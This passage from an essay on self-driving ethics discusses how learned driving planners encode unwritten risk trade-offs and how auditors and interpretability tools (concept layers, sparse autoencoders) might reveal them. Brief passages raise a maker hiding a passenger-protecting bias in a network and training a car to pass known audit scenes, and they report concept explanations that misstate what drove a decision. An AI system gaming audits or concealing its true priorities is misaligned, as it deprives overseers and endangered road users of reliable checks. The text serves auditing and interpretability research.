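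*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* objects that the resources this method needs grow exponentially with the number of features. De Haan and colleagues avoid trying every subset by giving each factor its own score, but this works well only if software has first separated the scene into distinct factors. That is much easier in Pong than on a city street, and they had not yet tried the method in realistic driving. They also point out that a developer may not be able to put a human driver into the dangerous situations where the driver's answer would be most useful.

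## Where are the values in a driving model that learned from examples?

A planner built on Goodall's formula contains a number for the severity of each injury, which anyone with the code can read. A network trained on recordings of driving has no such number, but it still trades one person's risk against another's whenever it passes a cyclist. An observer can try to infer from the car's behavior how much weight each person's risk receives.

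### An exchange rate that nobody wrote

Take a car that leaves a gap *d* when it passes a cyclist. A wider gap lowers the cyclist's chance of serious injury, *p_c*, and raises the passenger's, *p_p*, because the car moves closer to oncoming traffic. A planner with written weights would choose the gap that minimises

$$w_c\,p_c(d) + w_p\,p_p(d)$$

At the best gap, moving a little farther out adds exactly as much weighted risk for the passenger as it removes for the cyclist, so

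$$\frac{w_p}{w_c} = -\frac{p_c'(d)}{p_p'(d)}$$

where the dashes mean the change in each risk per extra centimetre. If one more centimetre would spare the cyclist four chances in ten billion and cost the passenger one, and the planner stops there, it counts the passenger's injury four times as heavily as the cyclist's.

In a written planner, the engineer sets the ratio and the gap follows from it, whereas a learned planner gets its gap from training, and an observer can only infer the ratio. The inferred ratio may be 4 on one road and 1 on the next. Inferring it also assumes that the planner estimates the risks correctly. A planner that weighed both people equally but underestimated the cyclist's danger by a factor of four would leave the same gap.

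### What sets the rate

In imitation learning, the training program penalises the network for departing from what the recorded driver did. If the penalty is the squared error, the network does best by copying the drivers' average across scenes that look alike. Suppose 80 drivers passed a cyclist at 1 metre and 20 at 1.6 metres. The network learns to pass at 1.12 metres. If an engineer then discards half of the close passes as poor driving, the average rises to 1.2 metres. The engineer has moved the car 8 centimetres further from every such cyclist without writing a rule about cyclists. Real training is more elaborate, but it depends on the choice of recordings in the same way.

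Filtering the data is a moral decision, even if the people who do it think of it as quality control. Tesla describes its core network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans", so somebody has to decide which driving qualifies. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy lists some of the ways Tesla selects recordings: triggers in customers' cars, small networks that search for particular scenarios, and comparisons of the model's prediction with what happened. The recorded drivers are also a particular group, people who drive Teslas in places where Tesla sells many cars.

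Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* that developers can introduce a written goal at this stage. A developer who wants the car to put pedestrians first can pick recordings of crossings, school zones and crowded streets. But choosing scenes doesn't set a weight for pedestrian safety, so the developer can't say how much more room the car will give a schoolchild until the network has been trained and tested.

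A reward is more explicit than examples, though it can leave out how to weigh harm to different people. Elluswamy says Tesla's simulator can be used for reinforcement learning, in which the car drives for a long time and the developers verify that it hits nothing. Suppose the reward deducts 1,000 points for any collision and one point for each second of delay. The car should then wait up to one second to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. But this reward treats all collisions alike, whoever is hurt, so running over a pedestrian loses the car as many points as denting a bumper.

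The person in the car may also influence the values the model learns. Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy* (2026) reports that Tesla removed the owner's maximum-speed setting and left five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which control the car's speed and how often it overtakes. When owners complained, Elluswamy answered in August 2026 that Tesla was working on better learning of the "user's implied preferences". A user can take over when the car drives too slowly, but a pedestrian who felt it pass too close has no comparable way to correct it. If Tesla trains on such corrections, it will be collecting the preferences of users but not of pedestrians.

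### Decisions made months in advance

A human driver chooses how to crash at the moment of the crash, whereas an automated car's choice, according to Goodall, follows from logic that someone developed months or years before. When nobody has to watch the road, nobody at the scene can make the moral decision, so the designers have to make it without seeing the situation.

The designers of a self-driving car can't list the streets, weather and people it will meet. For example, a pedestrian may jump to the same side that the car swerves to. The designers also can't fully predict the effects of the car's own hardware. If pedestrians notice a pale grey car later than an otherwise identical bright yellow one, the grey car will hit more of them, although no one treated the colour as a safety decision. A hot processor slows itself down, so on a hot day the car may finish fewer calculations and identify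 a distant object less well.

Deciding in advance what risks strangers will face isn't necessarily illegitimate. Lawmakers do it when they set a speed limit, and designers can at least rehearse a scene a million times. But designers who can't deduce the car's behaviour from its design have to discover it by testing, and they will never test every case.

Lundgren (2021) argues in *Ethical machine decisions and the input‑selection problem* that acting without full knowledge is itself a moral matter. How fast a car should go depends on how sure it needs to be that a shape beside the road is a tree and not a pedestrian. Lundgren's example is the fatal crash of an automated test car in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and did not identify her as being in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Investigators concluded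 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone. But the software also needed a policy for driving towards an object it could not identify, and a cautious policy protects people the software has not recognized.

A network that imitates human drivers learns from them when to slow down, but their policy suits the network poorly. Drivers in the recordings slowed down when they themselves could not make something out. Other things will confuse the camera and the network, and the recordings may contain no example of a driver slowing down for those.

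### The case for learning values from drivers

Elluswamy defends learning from examples on the grounds that human values are easier to learn from data than to codify. He makes this argument in a post that qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces at length. In his talk, he points out that how early to brake for an obstacle depends on speed and situation, and that drivers dislike braking that comes too soon or too late. He also shows one Tesla waiting for the last of several chickens to cross the road, and another reversing to go around geese that are standing still. Teslarati quotes his conclusion that robots trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

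Goodall worried about networks, but he also gave an argument for this view. Translation programs that learned from examples did much better than earlier ones that used rules written by experts. He thought ethics might be similar, because people often recognise the right act without being able to state the rule behind it.

The examples of the chickens and geese are persuasive because almost everyone agrees about them and waiting takes a few seconds. They are little help with cases in which a passenger gains at a cyclist's expense. In those cases the recordings show what drivers do, and Goodall warns that this can differ from what they believe is right. Speeding is an everyday example. To support its request to exceed detected speed limits in Europe, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected driving samples in which its system had done so. It reports that the car drove at or below the median speed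 of surrounding traffic in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases. This is good evidence that the car drives like the traffic around it, but someone trying to cross the road might still prefer that it kept to the limit.

A network may also copy a value without the reason for it. qwagrox, a blogger, suggests that a network trained on drivers who avoid puddles might learn only to steer round large dark reflective patches, and would then swerve for a sheet of black plastic. qwagrox reports no test of this, but de Haan and colleagues found the same kind of error in their experiments. Gros and colleagues say that networks without explicit goals may favour efficiency or convenience over safety, though they don't measure this in any car. They propose an explicit ethical goal built from people's moral judgements.

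### A preference for the car's own passengers

Goodall's more serious worry is that a maker could deliberately hide its choice of values in the network. Ethics would probably require the car to value everyone equally, but customers may refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them for a stranger. A maker could therefore build in some self-protection, which he writes would come to light only through long-term crash trends.

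A maker could train a network to favor the car's occupants without writing an explicit rule. It could keep only the recordings in which drivers protected themselves, or penalize harm inside the car more heavily. The choice of what to measure could also create this bias by accident. Tesla cites airbag deployments in its safety evidence as an example of high-severity collisions. A car can badly injure a pedestrian without slowing down enough to trigger an airbag, so a developer who tuned a network only to reduce airbag deployments would mostly be protecting people in vehicles.

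Crash trends would expose the bias very slowly. Assume that in half of a neutral car's fatal crashes the victim is outside the car, and that a hidden preference raises this to 60 per cent. With *n* fatal crashes, the standard error of the share, the typical size of its chance variation, is √(0.25/*n*). The 10-point gap reaches twice the standard error at 100 fatal crashes. Goodall lists an American rate of one vehicle in a fatal crash per 65 million miles, so 100 crashes would take 6.5 billion miles. Tesla owners have driven about that far with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but the software changed over those several years and a driver was ready to take over.

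Even then, the share of victims outside the car would also rise if owners used the software more in cities. Tesla concedes that its fleet-wide figures do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity.

### Paired scenes

An outside auditor could get an answer sooner by running pairs of simulations that differ only in who bears the risk. For instance, a worker steps into the lane too late for the car to stop, but the car can avoid him by swerving right. In one version, swerving endangers the passenger because there is a concrete wall on the right. The other version replaces the wall with a bystander, who bears the risk instead. The auditor sets the distances so that swerving carries the same chance of the same injury in both versions, then counts how often the car swerves in each.

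Say it swerves in 60 of 100 runs when the bystander would bear the risk and in 50 of 100 when the passenger would. This looks like favouritism, but the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.07$$

or 7 points. The 95 per cent range runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the result proves little, and a neutral car could easily have produced it. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same percentages, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the range narrows to between 6 and 14. Chance is then a very poor explanation.

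Each of the thousand runs needs a different scene, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The auditor varies the light, the speed, the road and the worker's clothing, and builds both versions from each variation. Comparing the two versions within each pair also makes the estimate more precise. If the car acts alike in 860 of 1,000 pairs, swerves towards the bystander but not the wall in 120, and towards the wall but not the bystander in 20, the gap is still 10 points, but the standard error drops to 1.1 points.

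Even a difference this clear may arise because a wall doesn't look like a person, and the network learned to avoid walls for reasons that have nothing to do with passengers. The auditor can check by changing how dangerous each swerve is, for example by turning the wall so that the car would only graze it. If the car avoids the harmless wall just as often, it is reacting to the wall rather than the danger. If it swerves less often as the danger rises, the auditor can look for the point at which it swerves equally often in both versions. If this happens when the passenger's chance of serious injury is 1 per cent and the bystander's is 4 per cent, the car's unwritten exchange rate is four to one, meaning that it treats the passenger's risk as four times as important as the bystander's.

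Tesla already has a tool that could do much of this. Elluswamy showed a recorded scene that engineers had altered so that one vehicle cut across the car's path while the others moved as before. An outside auditor would need access to that simulator and to the driving software, or would have to build a substitute. Tesla's simulator is itself a neural network that generates video, so the auditor would also have to confirm that an inserted pedestrian looks enough like a real one. The test scenes would have to stay secret, or a maker could train the car to pass them.

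The larger difficulty is covering enough situations. Five speeds, four kinds of weather, ten road layouts, and day or night make 400 combinations. Testing each with 1,000 pairs of runs takes 800,000 runs, which a computer can manage. But if the auditor flags every gap outside the 95 per cent range, a neutral car would fail about 20 of the 400 comparisons by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter. The audit would also miss any preference that appears only in situations outside the 400. Every software update requires a new audit, since retraining can change any of the results.

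### Testing a ban on personal features

In 2017 the ethics commission of the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving. One rule forbids software to distinguish between people by personal features such as age or gender in an unavoidable accident. A maker could break this rule without meaning to. Goodall quotes an analysis of American crash data which found that, when two cars collide, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a woman 28 per cent more likely than a man of similar age. A reward that scored simulated deaths realistically would therefore push a network to steer towards a car driven by a young man, even if no line of code mentioned age or sex.

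One way to show that a planner complies with the German rule is to withhold the features it must not use. Lundgren describes a car that must choose between a child and a grandmother but can't tell a grandmother from any other adult. He uses the case to show that even a machine with a perfect moral theory goes wrong when it lacks a relevant fact. The same limitation helps with the German rule, because a planner can't discriminate by a feature it never receives. In a modular system, an engineer could pass the planner only each person's position, speed and direction. Some information about age would still get through, because a small child and an old man move differently. Withholding age isn't possible with an end-to-end model, because it receives the pixels themselves.

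A driving model also needs information about age because a child on the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road. A car that ignored this difference would be more dangerous to children. The network should therefore use age to predict movement but not to choose whom to hit, although a network trained as a whole has no boundary between these two tasks.

That leaves testing. An auditor swaps an adult for a child of the same predicted movement, or a man for a woman, and looks for a change in the car's choice. If the car behaves identically in 3,000 pairs, the auditor can state with 95 per cent confidence that it would behave differently in fewer than about one such pair in 1,000, because

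$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

This bound applies only to scenes like those in the test. It cannot prove that the network obeys the rule, and a regulator who accepted it would first have to decide how rare violations must be. Read strictly, the German rule allows no acceptable rate of violations, which suggests that it was meant for systems that follow written instructions.

### Pedestrians whom detectors miss

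A planner that treats everyone equally does not help a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the detection software of the time performed clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, repeated the test with eight neural detectors, four built for objects in general and four for pedestrians, on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child, which gave 16,070 labels for gender and 20,115 for age. To keep the labels reliable, the study included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. One American dataset already had 3,513 labels for skin tone.

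| Groups compared | Average gap in the share of people missed |
|---|---|
| Children and adults | 20.14% |
| Women and men | 1.19% |
| Darker and lighter skin | 0.44% |

The detectors missed children far more often than adults. The overall gender gap was small, but at night they missed a higher proportion of women than men.

Studies disagree about whether detectors work better on people with lighter skin. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites an earlier test in which they did, while Li and colleagues found almost no overall difference. The earlier test covered two detectors and Li and colleagues tested eight, so the choice of detectors may explain some of the disagreement. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* also suggests that newer detectors, whose attention mechanism takes in the whole image, may rely more on the whole figure and less on a few pixels of exposed skin.

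Children's smaller size may explain part of the age gap. If a camera shows a 1.8-metre adult as 90 pixels tall, a 1.1-metre child at the same distance is only 55 pixels tall and harder to find. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares miss rates by the position of the legs and elbows, the direction a person faces and which joints are hidden, then examines whether the differences persist after controlling for the person's height in the image. The child is in the same danger whatever the cause, but engineers need to know it because a sharper camera might fix a problem of size, while a shortage of children in the training images calls for more images of children.

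None of these figures is a collision rate. The detectors in Li and colleagues' study are public research models, though one belongs to a family that Baidu's Apollo driving system has used. The study tested them on single images, whereas a car's camera captures a pedestrian in many frames, so a child missed in one frame may be detected in the next. Some cars also have radar or laser sensors. But misses in successive frames are not independent, since a child's small size and dark coat can cause the detector to miss the child several times in a row.

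An end-to-end model need not produce a list of pedestrians, so it may not have a separate miss rate to measure. The auditor can return to paired scenes, replace the adult with a child and compare where the car starts to brake. If it brakes later for the child, she has less protection, and the auditor can measure the difference in metres without examining the network's internals. But the test can't distinguish a network that failed to detect her from one that detected her and gave her too little weight. Somebody has to examine the internals to find out which fault the network has, and the distinction matters because training on more pictures of children might fix only the first.

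## Can human concepts be found in the network or built into it?

An engineer who wants to know whether a network failed to detect a child, or detected her but gave her too little weight, has to look inside the network, which contains only unlabeled numbers. One approach is to match these numbers to human concepts such as "close to cyclist". Developers can build a layer of named concepts into a planner, so that every decision has to pass through it, or they can search a trained network for recurring patterns and name them afterwards.

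### A layer of concepts inside the planner

Researchers at MIT and Motional built such a layer, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and installed it in a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026. CW-Net is based on the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of concepts and then works out its answer from that list alone. But CW-Net adds the bottleneck to a planner that already works.

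The original planner has an encoder that condenses the sensor data into a summary of the scene, and a final stage that scores candidate trajectories and picks the best. CW-Net keeps the encoder's weights fixed. For each candidate trajectory, a concept classifier turns the encoder's numbers into one value per concept, measuring how strongly that concept applies. A new reward layer then scores the candidate using only these values. The car follows the candidate with the highest score, and a screen shows which concepts are active. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples, with several labelled concepts in each scene, and designed it to mimic the original planner's driving.

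Suppose, as an invented case, that the reward layer simply adds up weighted concept values:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_k w_k\, c_k(\tau)$$

Here *c_k(τ)* is the value of concept *k* for trajectory *τ*, and *w_k* is its weight. The planner has two concepts and two candidates:

| Candidate | "Approaching stopped vehicle" (weight +2) | "Close to another vehicle" (weight −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
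| Continue | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The car brakes. If an engineer sets the first concept to zero for both candidates, each scores −0.1 and they tie, so the first concept accounts for the whole preference for braking. In a weighted sum, the difference between two candidates' scores is the sum of the differences in each concept's contribution. Removing a concept therefore gives the same answer as computing its Shapley value, unlike in the unit that brakes early for a pedestrian on a wet road.

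Each value describes a trajectory in its scene. Drivers brake when they approach a stopped vehicle, so the label fits the braking trajectory better than the other one. The positive weight therefore does not mean that the car should seek out stopped vehicles.

The explanation applies only to the planner with the new layers. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the study's senior authors, reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1 per cent of leading planners'. Two planners with nearly the same average performance can still disagree in rare scenes, and these include most of the crashes in which a car must endanger one person or another. If a company used the original planner to drive and CW-Net only to interpret it, the explanation might describe a choice that the original planner would not have made.

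### A cone, a cyclist and some parked cars

For the road tests, Motional used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. An experienced safety operator sat in the driver's seat while the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Ruling out the cone needed no new software, but CW-Net also gave the engineers a suggestion about where to look next, which they would otherwise have needed many more experiments to find.

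The cyclist test is more instructive because nothing looked wrong. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, and the safety driver reasonably assumed that it stopped because it had detected him. CW-Net indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. Follow-up analyses confirmed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit him, and that a separate safety layer had stopped the car when it got too close. MIT News says the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov says the vehicle did detect him. Both can be right if another part of the car's software detected the cyclist and the planner didn't use that information.

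Anyone who judged this car by its behaviour would have concluded that it protected cyclists. How far that protection extends depends on which part of the system makes the car brake. Suppose the safety layer brakes at 6 metres per second squared once a cyclist is 5 metres ahead. From 20 km/h the car stops in 2.6 metres, but above about 28 km/h it can't stop within 5 metres and hits the cyclist. A planner that recognised the cyclist from farther away would have slowed down earlier. When the safety driver learned that only the safety layer was protecting the cyclist, he rightly became more careful around him.

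The same test contradicts Tomov's claim, in Motional's account, that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The car braked in front of the cyclist because a safety layer overrode the planner, and no concept triggered the stop. CW-Net explains only what the planner chose, so a display in a real car would also have to show when another system has overridden the planner.

In another test described in the preprint, with parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net whose concepts did not feed into the reward. The labels were a side output, like the pedestrian outline that Tesla's engineers can have their network draw. They may have helped the driver anticipate the car's behavior, but they are not evidence that the displayed concepts caused its choices.

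The researchers also ran online studies in which people without special training predicted what the car would do in situations recorded in Las Vegas. The 2024 preprint reports 120 participants. According to MIT News, which describes the published version, CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' predictions.

This result is useful for anyone who has to supervise such a car, but people can predict the car's behaviour without knowing its cause. A screen that only displayed "about to brake" would also help people predict braking. Participants could do well with any label that regularly appears before a manoeuvre, whether or not the planner used it.

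### What a label means when it is often wrong

The 2024 preprint gives the concept classifier an F1 score of 0.31. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of displayed labels that are correct, with recall *Q*, the share of true cases that get the label:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. If precision and recall were equal, each would be 0.31, so about seven in ten labels would be wrong and the classifier would miss about seven in ten true cases. If it instead caught half the true cases, fewer than one in four labels would be correct. The score covers many concepts together, so some labels may be much more reliable than others.

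A low score does not by itself refute the claim that the explanations are causally faithful. When the car stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there, the label may have correctly described why the planner braked, even though it was wrong about the track. The reward layer received a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", so it scored braking higher. An engineer needs to know that, and an accurate label for the empty track would have hidden it.

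However, the faithfulness claim starts at the concept values, so it doesn't explain why a value was high. Tomov says the planner was hallucinating a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. The encoder may instead have responded to something else, such as a barrier, and the classifier may have given it the closest label on its list. The screen would look the same in both cases. An engineer could tell them apart by changing the scene, for example by covering the barrier, and checking whether the concept's value falls.

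The error rate matters most to people who take the label literally. Suppose "approaching stopped vehicle" appears ten times, but there is a stopped vehicle in only three of those cases. The planner may have used the value all ten times, and if so, each explanation is faithful. But a passenger who concludes that this car brakes for stopped vehicles has learned the wrong rule, since most of the time it braked for something else. In practice, the label means "whatever makes this classifier respond", and someone would have to collect many examples to find out what that is.

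A missing label is just as hard to interpret. If a car passes a cyclist and "close to cyclist" does not appear, the planner may be ignoring the cyclist, or the encoder may have represented the cyclist in a form the classifier doesn't recognise. In the second case, the reward layer can't respond to the cyclist through that concept, but the cyclist might affect the score by raising the value of another concept. This is why the follow-up analysis in the cyclist test was important.

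### Whether the displayed concept carried the decision

In CW-Net, everything the reward layer uses passes through the concepts, but not necessarily through the concept shown on the screen. Suppose the invented planner above had a third concept, "near a crossing", with a weight of 6 and values of 0.3 for braking and 0.1 for continuing. This concept would add 1.2 to the gap between the two candidates, as much as "approaching stopped vehicle" adds. If the screen showed only concepts with values above 0.5, it would leave out half the reason for braking.

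Rountree and colleagues measured how much this happens. Their group at MIT includes Julie Shah, a senior author on the CW-Net study, so the group is partly correcting its own work. They took pairs of similar inputs with different concept labels, such as a left turn and a right turn, swapped the concept values between them one group at a time, and recorded how far the output moved. They averaged the results over every order of swapping, as the Shapley value does, and calculated what share of the total movement came from "active" concepts, meaning those labelled as present. In a faithful model, this share should be close to 100 per cent.

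They applied the test to CW-Net's architecture in two simulated tasks. In one, an aircraft follows another through climbs, dives and turns. In the other, a car drives round the track of a simple video game, CarRacing. They compared CW-Net's architecture with their own design, CCW-Net, whose first C stands for "causal". On photographs of birds, they compared CCW-Net with an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

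| Task | Older model | Share of effect from active concepts, older model | Share of effect from active concepts, CCW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an aircraft | CW-Net | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| CarRacing | CW-Net | 33.1% | 89.8% |
| Naming bird species | Concept bottleneck | 41.6% | 91.3% |

The aircraft task has four concepts, two of which are active at any time, and the driving game has three, one of which is active. If all the concepts affected the controls equally, the active ones would account for 50 per cent of the effect in the aircraft task and 33.3 per cent in the driving game. CW-Net's scores were almost exactly these, even though it identified the concepts correctly in at least 90 per cent of cases on both tasks. A correct label for the scene can therefore give almost no information about what influenced the controls.

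Results from the driving game suggest a reason. In the game, CW-Net has three concept values, for left, right and straight, and the car has three controls, for steering, throttle and brake. CW-Net copied the expert's actions far more closely than CCW-Net, with a squared error of 0.0015 against 0.0419. Three yes-or-no labels could hardly contain that much detail about steering, so the decimals of the three values probably carried it. For example, the final layer might use a value of 0.21 for "left" on a right-hand bend as information that none of the labels describe.

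CCW-Net tries to prevent this partly through its structure and partly through its training. It represents each concept as a list of numbers, or vector, whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how. When a concept is absent, its vector shrinks towards zero, so it has almost nothing to contribute. The training program then adds penalties for breaking three conditions:

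- Necessity: a concept that is absent from a scene should not affect the output.
- Sufficiency: the contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the expert's action.
- Independence: the separate contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

These penalties account for less of the improvement than the structure does. Without them, the active share was still 88.1 per cent on the aircraft task and 87.5 per cent in the driving game, and the uncertainty ranges overlap with those of the full version. Rountree and colleagues did not use the penalties on the bird photographs.

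The necessity condition also makes it harder to test the model by changing its concepts. To enforce the condition, the training program switches an absent concept to present and penalises any change in the output. If an engineer then switched on "close to cyclist" in an empty street to see whether the car would brake, the output would tend to stay the same, so the test would reveal little about how the network responds to real cyclists. The condition also excludes ordinary reasons based on something's absence, as when a driver keeps going because nobody is on the crossing.

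Careless labelling damages these explanations but barely changes the usual scores. In further runs, Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10 per cent of the concept labels. The active share fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent on the aircraft task and from 75.3 to 61.8 per cent in the driving game, while concept accuracy hardly changed. Labelling only a tenth of the data did much less harm. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to label fewer scenes and check them carefully.

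None of this shows how faithful the labels in Motional's car were, because Rountree and colleagues did not test that planner. They tested a simulated aircraft with four concepts, which is very different from a robotaxi in Las Vegas. But their measurement works on any model whose output depends only on its concepts, so Motional could run it on its own planner. Because of the problem shown by the empty track, they must also limit their claim to how concepts affect the output, and they do not claim to explain how the street produced those concepts.

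### Searching a finished network for patterns

CW-Net can only find concepts that someone has chosen and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, looks for patterns without using labels. It rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary.

It is needed because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network stores more features than it has units. Suppose two units produce the numbers (1, 0) for a pedestrian, (0, 1) for a red light and (1, 1) for a left-hand bend. The first unit responds to both pedestrians and bends, so its value alone identifies neither. A sparse autoencoder could learn all three patterns as separate features. It computes

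$$z = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x,\ k)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

where *x* is the list of internal numbers, *z* holds the strengths of the features, and *x̂* is the attempt to rebuild *x* from them. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any that are negative. Training adjusts the two sets of weights, *W*, until *x̂* is close to *x*.

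Limiting the number of features makes the result readable but can mislead. With *k* set to 1, the autoencoder would represent (1, 1) as a bend, even if the scene was a straight road with a pedestrian and a red light. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which interpretation is right.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a small end-to-end planner. The planner receives an image from one front camera, the last four seconds of the car's own motion, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It proposes 50 five-second trajectories and selects the one it predicts will be closest to what the human driver did.

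Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active together and found four clusters. One was active in left turns, one in right turns, one when the car drove straight ahead slowly or stood still, and one when it drove straight ahead fast. They could use the most active cluster to tell which way the car was supposed to go in 98.3 per cent of scenes.

That number is less impressive than it looks because the planner receives the route instruction as an input, so the clusters show that the autoencoder can recover information the planner was given. To see what else the features contained, Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with different instructions and past motions. The instruction and the past motion, separately and together, explained 67 per cent of the variation in the features. The image contributed to only about a third, and more than half of that depended on how the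 image was combined with the other inputs. Researchers studying how this planner represents pedestrians would have to look in the third that involves the image.

They used an image-editing program to turn green lights red, insert stop signs, and add pedestrians at crossings in the camera images, while keeping the other inputs fixed. In their example of a light turned red, a few features changed strongly and the selected trajectory changed from driving on to stopping. This is a good way to connect a feature to something on the street, as long as the edited picture looks real.

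Gagvani and colleagues then increased features directly to see whether the car braked harder. If a feature becomes more active when a pedestrian appears, and the planner uses it to stop for her, increasing it should produce braking. The direction matched in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the first accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the second. Gagvani and colleagues call the relationship positive but moderate. It is too weak for an engineer to assume that a feature that responds to pedestrians makes the car brake.

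They also used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 proposals, which brought the selected trajectory 3.44 per cent closer to the human driver's. The same correction using the planner's raw internal numbers achieved 80 per cent of that improvement, so translating those numbers into features added a little. All of these tests compared trajectories with recordings, and the planner never drove, so nobody knows how a car with an altered feature would behave once its actions began to change the scene.

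### From features to trajectory scores

A decision is easier to analyse if the planner scores different aspects of each trajectory separately. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad. GTRS has separate outputs for progress, collisions, staying on the drivable area, traffic lights and other criteria. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder just before these outputs to estimate how much each feature contributed to each score.

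They chose an autoencoder with 256 features, of which 64 can be active at once. To name a feature, they looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly. Several features respond to a car ahead and differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Motzkus and Bernhard say that naming every feature is generally not feasible. A list of named features may therefore leave out one that affects how the self-driving car treats people.

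In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active because the car could have turned left, but it lowered the score of the chosen trajectory, which went straight. Listing only the active features would have made the markings look like a reason for going straight. Similarly, a passenger's screen could show "close to cyclist" because the planner represents the cyclist, even if it does nothing to protect them.

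The features for a car ahead affected all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, where a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. Relying partly on the other car to judge whether the light is being obeyed is the same kind of error as braking because of the dashboard light, but the researchers found this one in a driving model. For trajectories that would have hit the car ahead, the features influenced the collision scores much more strongly, as they should.

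Removing an input is simpler than searching for a hidden preference, and it can show which information a planner ignores when dividing risk. When the researchers removed the image from iPad's rear camera, the features did not change, and the researchers found no measurable influence of that camera on the output. A motorcyclist following closely is at risk whenever the car brakes hard, but a planner that doesn't use the rear view can't take that risk into account unless another sensor reports it.

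Motzkus and Bernhard then changed how GTRS drives by setting three features to zero, one that lowered several scores and two that correlated with it. The overall benchmark score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Part of that gain only made up for the drop caused by adding the autoencoder, since the original model scored 0.524 without it.

| Score | With autoencoder | After removing three features |
|---|---|---|
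| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The collision score moved about two-thirds of the way to a perfect 1, while progress fell by 0.1. The researchers accepted slower trips in exchange for a lower risk of collision. The overall score improved because of how the benchmark's designers weighted progress and safety. Most people would probably agree with that weighting here, but it is a moral judgement built into the benchmark, whether or not anyone discusses it.

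The change also worked without an explanation in human terms. Motzkus and Bernhard selected the three features by their effect on the scores and did not say what in the street activates them. An engineer could use this method to make the car more cautious without being able to tell a pedestrian why it had been less cautious before.

### The concepts are not moral ones

The concepts in all these studies describe traffic. They include approaching a stopped vehicle, turning left, driving fast, a red light, a car ahead and yellow markings. "Close to cyclist" comes nearest to a moral concept because it identifies a person at risk. None of the concepts describes one person bearing a risk so that another can be safer or arrive sooner.

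A concept layer might still make some of the planner's values readable. Suppose a planner like CW-Net gives "close to cyclist" a weight of −3 and "close to another vehicle" a weight of −1. An auditor could read these weights without running thousands of paired scenes, and might conclude that the planner gives cyclists three times the priority of other vehicles.

But the concept values measure how well a label fits, not how likely or severe an injury is. Suppose annotators applied the label "close to cyclist" to any gap under 2 metres. A good classifier would then give almost the same value at 1.9 metres as at half a metre, so the reward layer would score the two gaps almost equally. If the planner did keep a wider gap, the information about distance would have to come from small differences in the values, which the label doesn't explain. CCW-Net's vectors can hold this information in their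 direction, but that direction is again a list of unnamed numbers.

To add a concept such as "endangers the cyclist to spare the passenger", developers would need people to label scenes with it, and those people would disagree much more often than they do about whether a vehicle has stopped. If a majority vote settled each label, the disagreement would remain in the data as inconsistent labels. In Rountree and colleagues' experiments, errors in one out of ten labels weakened the link between the concepts and the output but barely lowered the accuracy score.

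## Can a car's own account of its reasons be believed?

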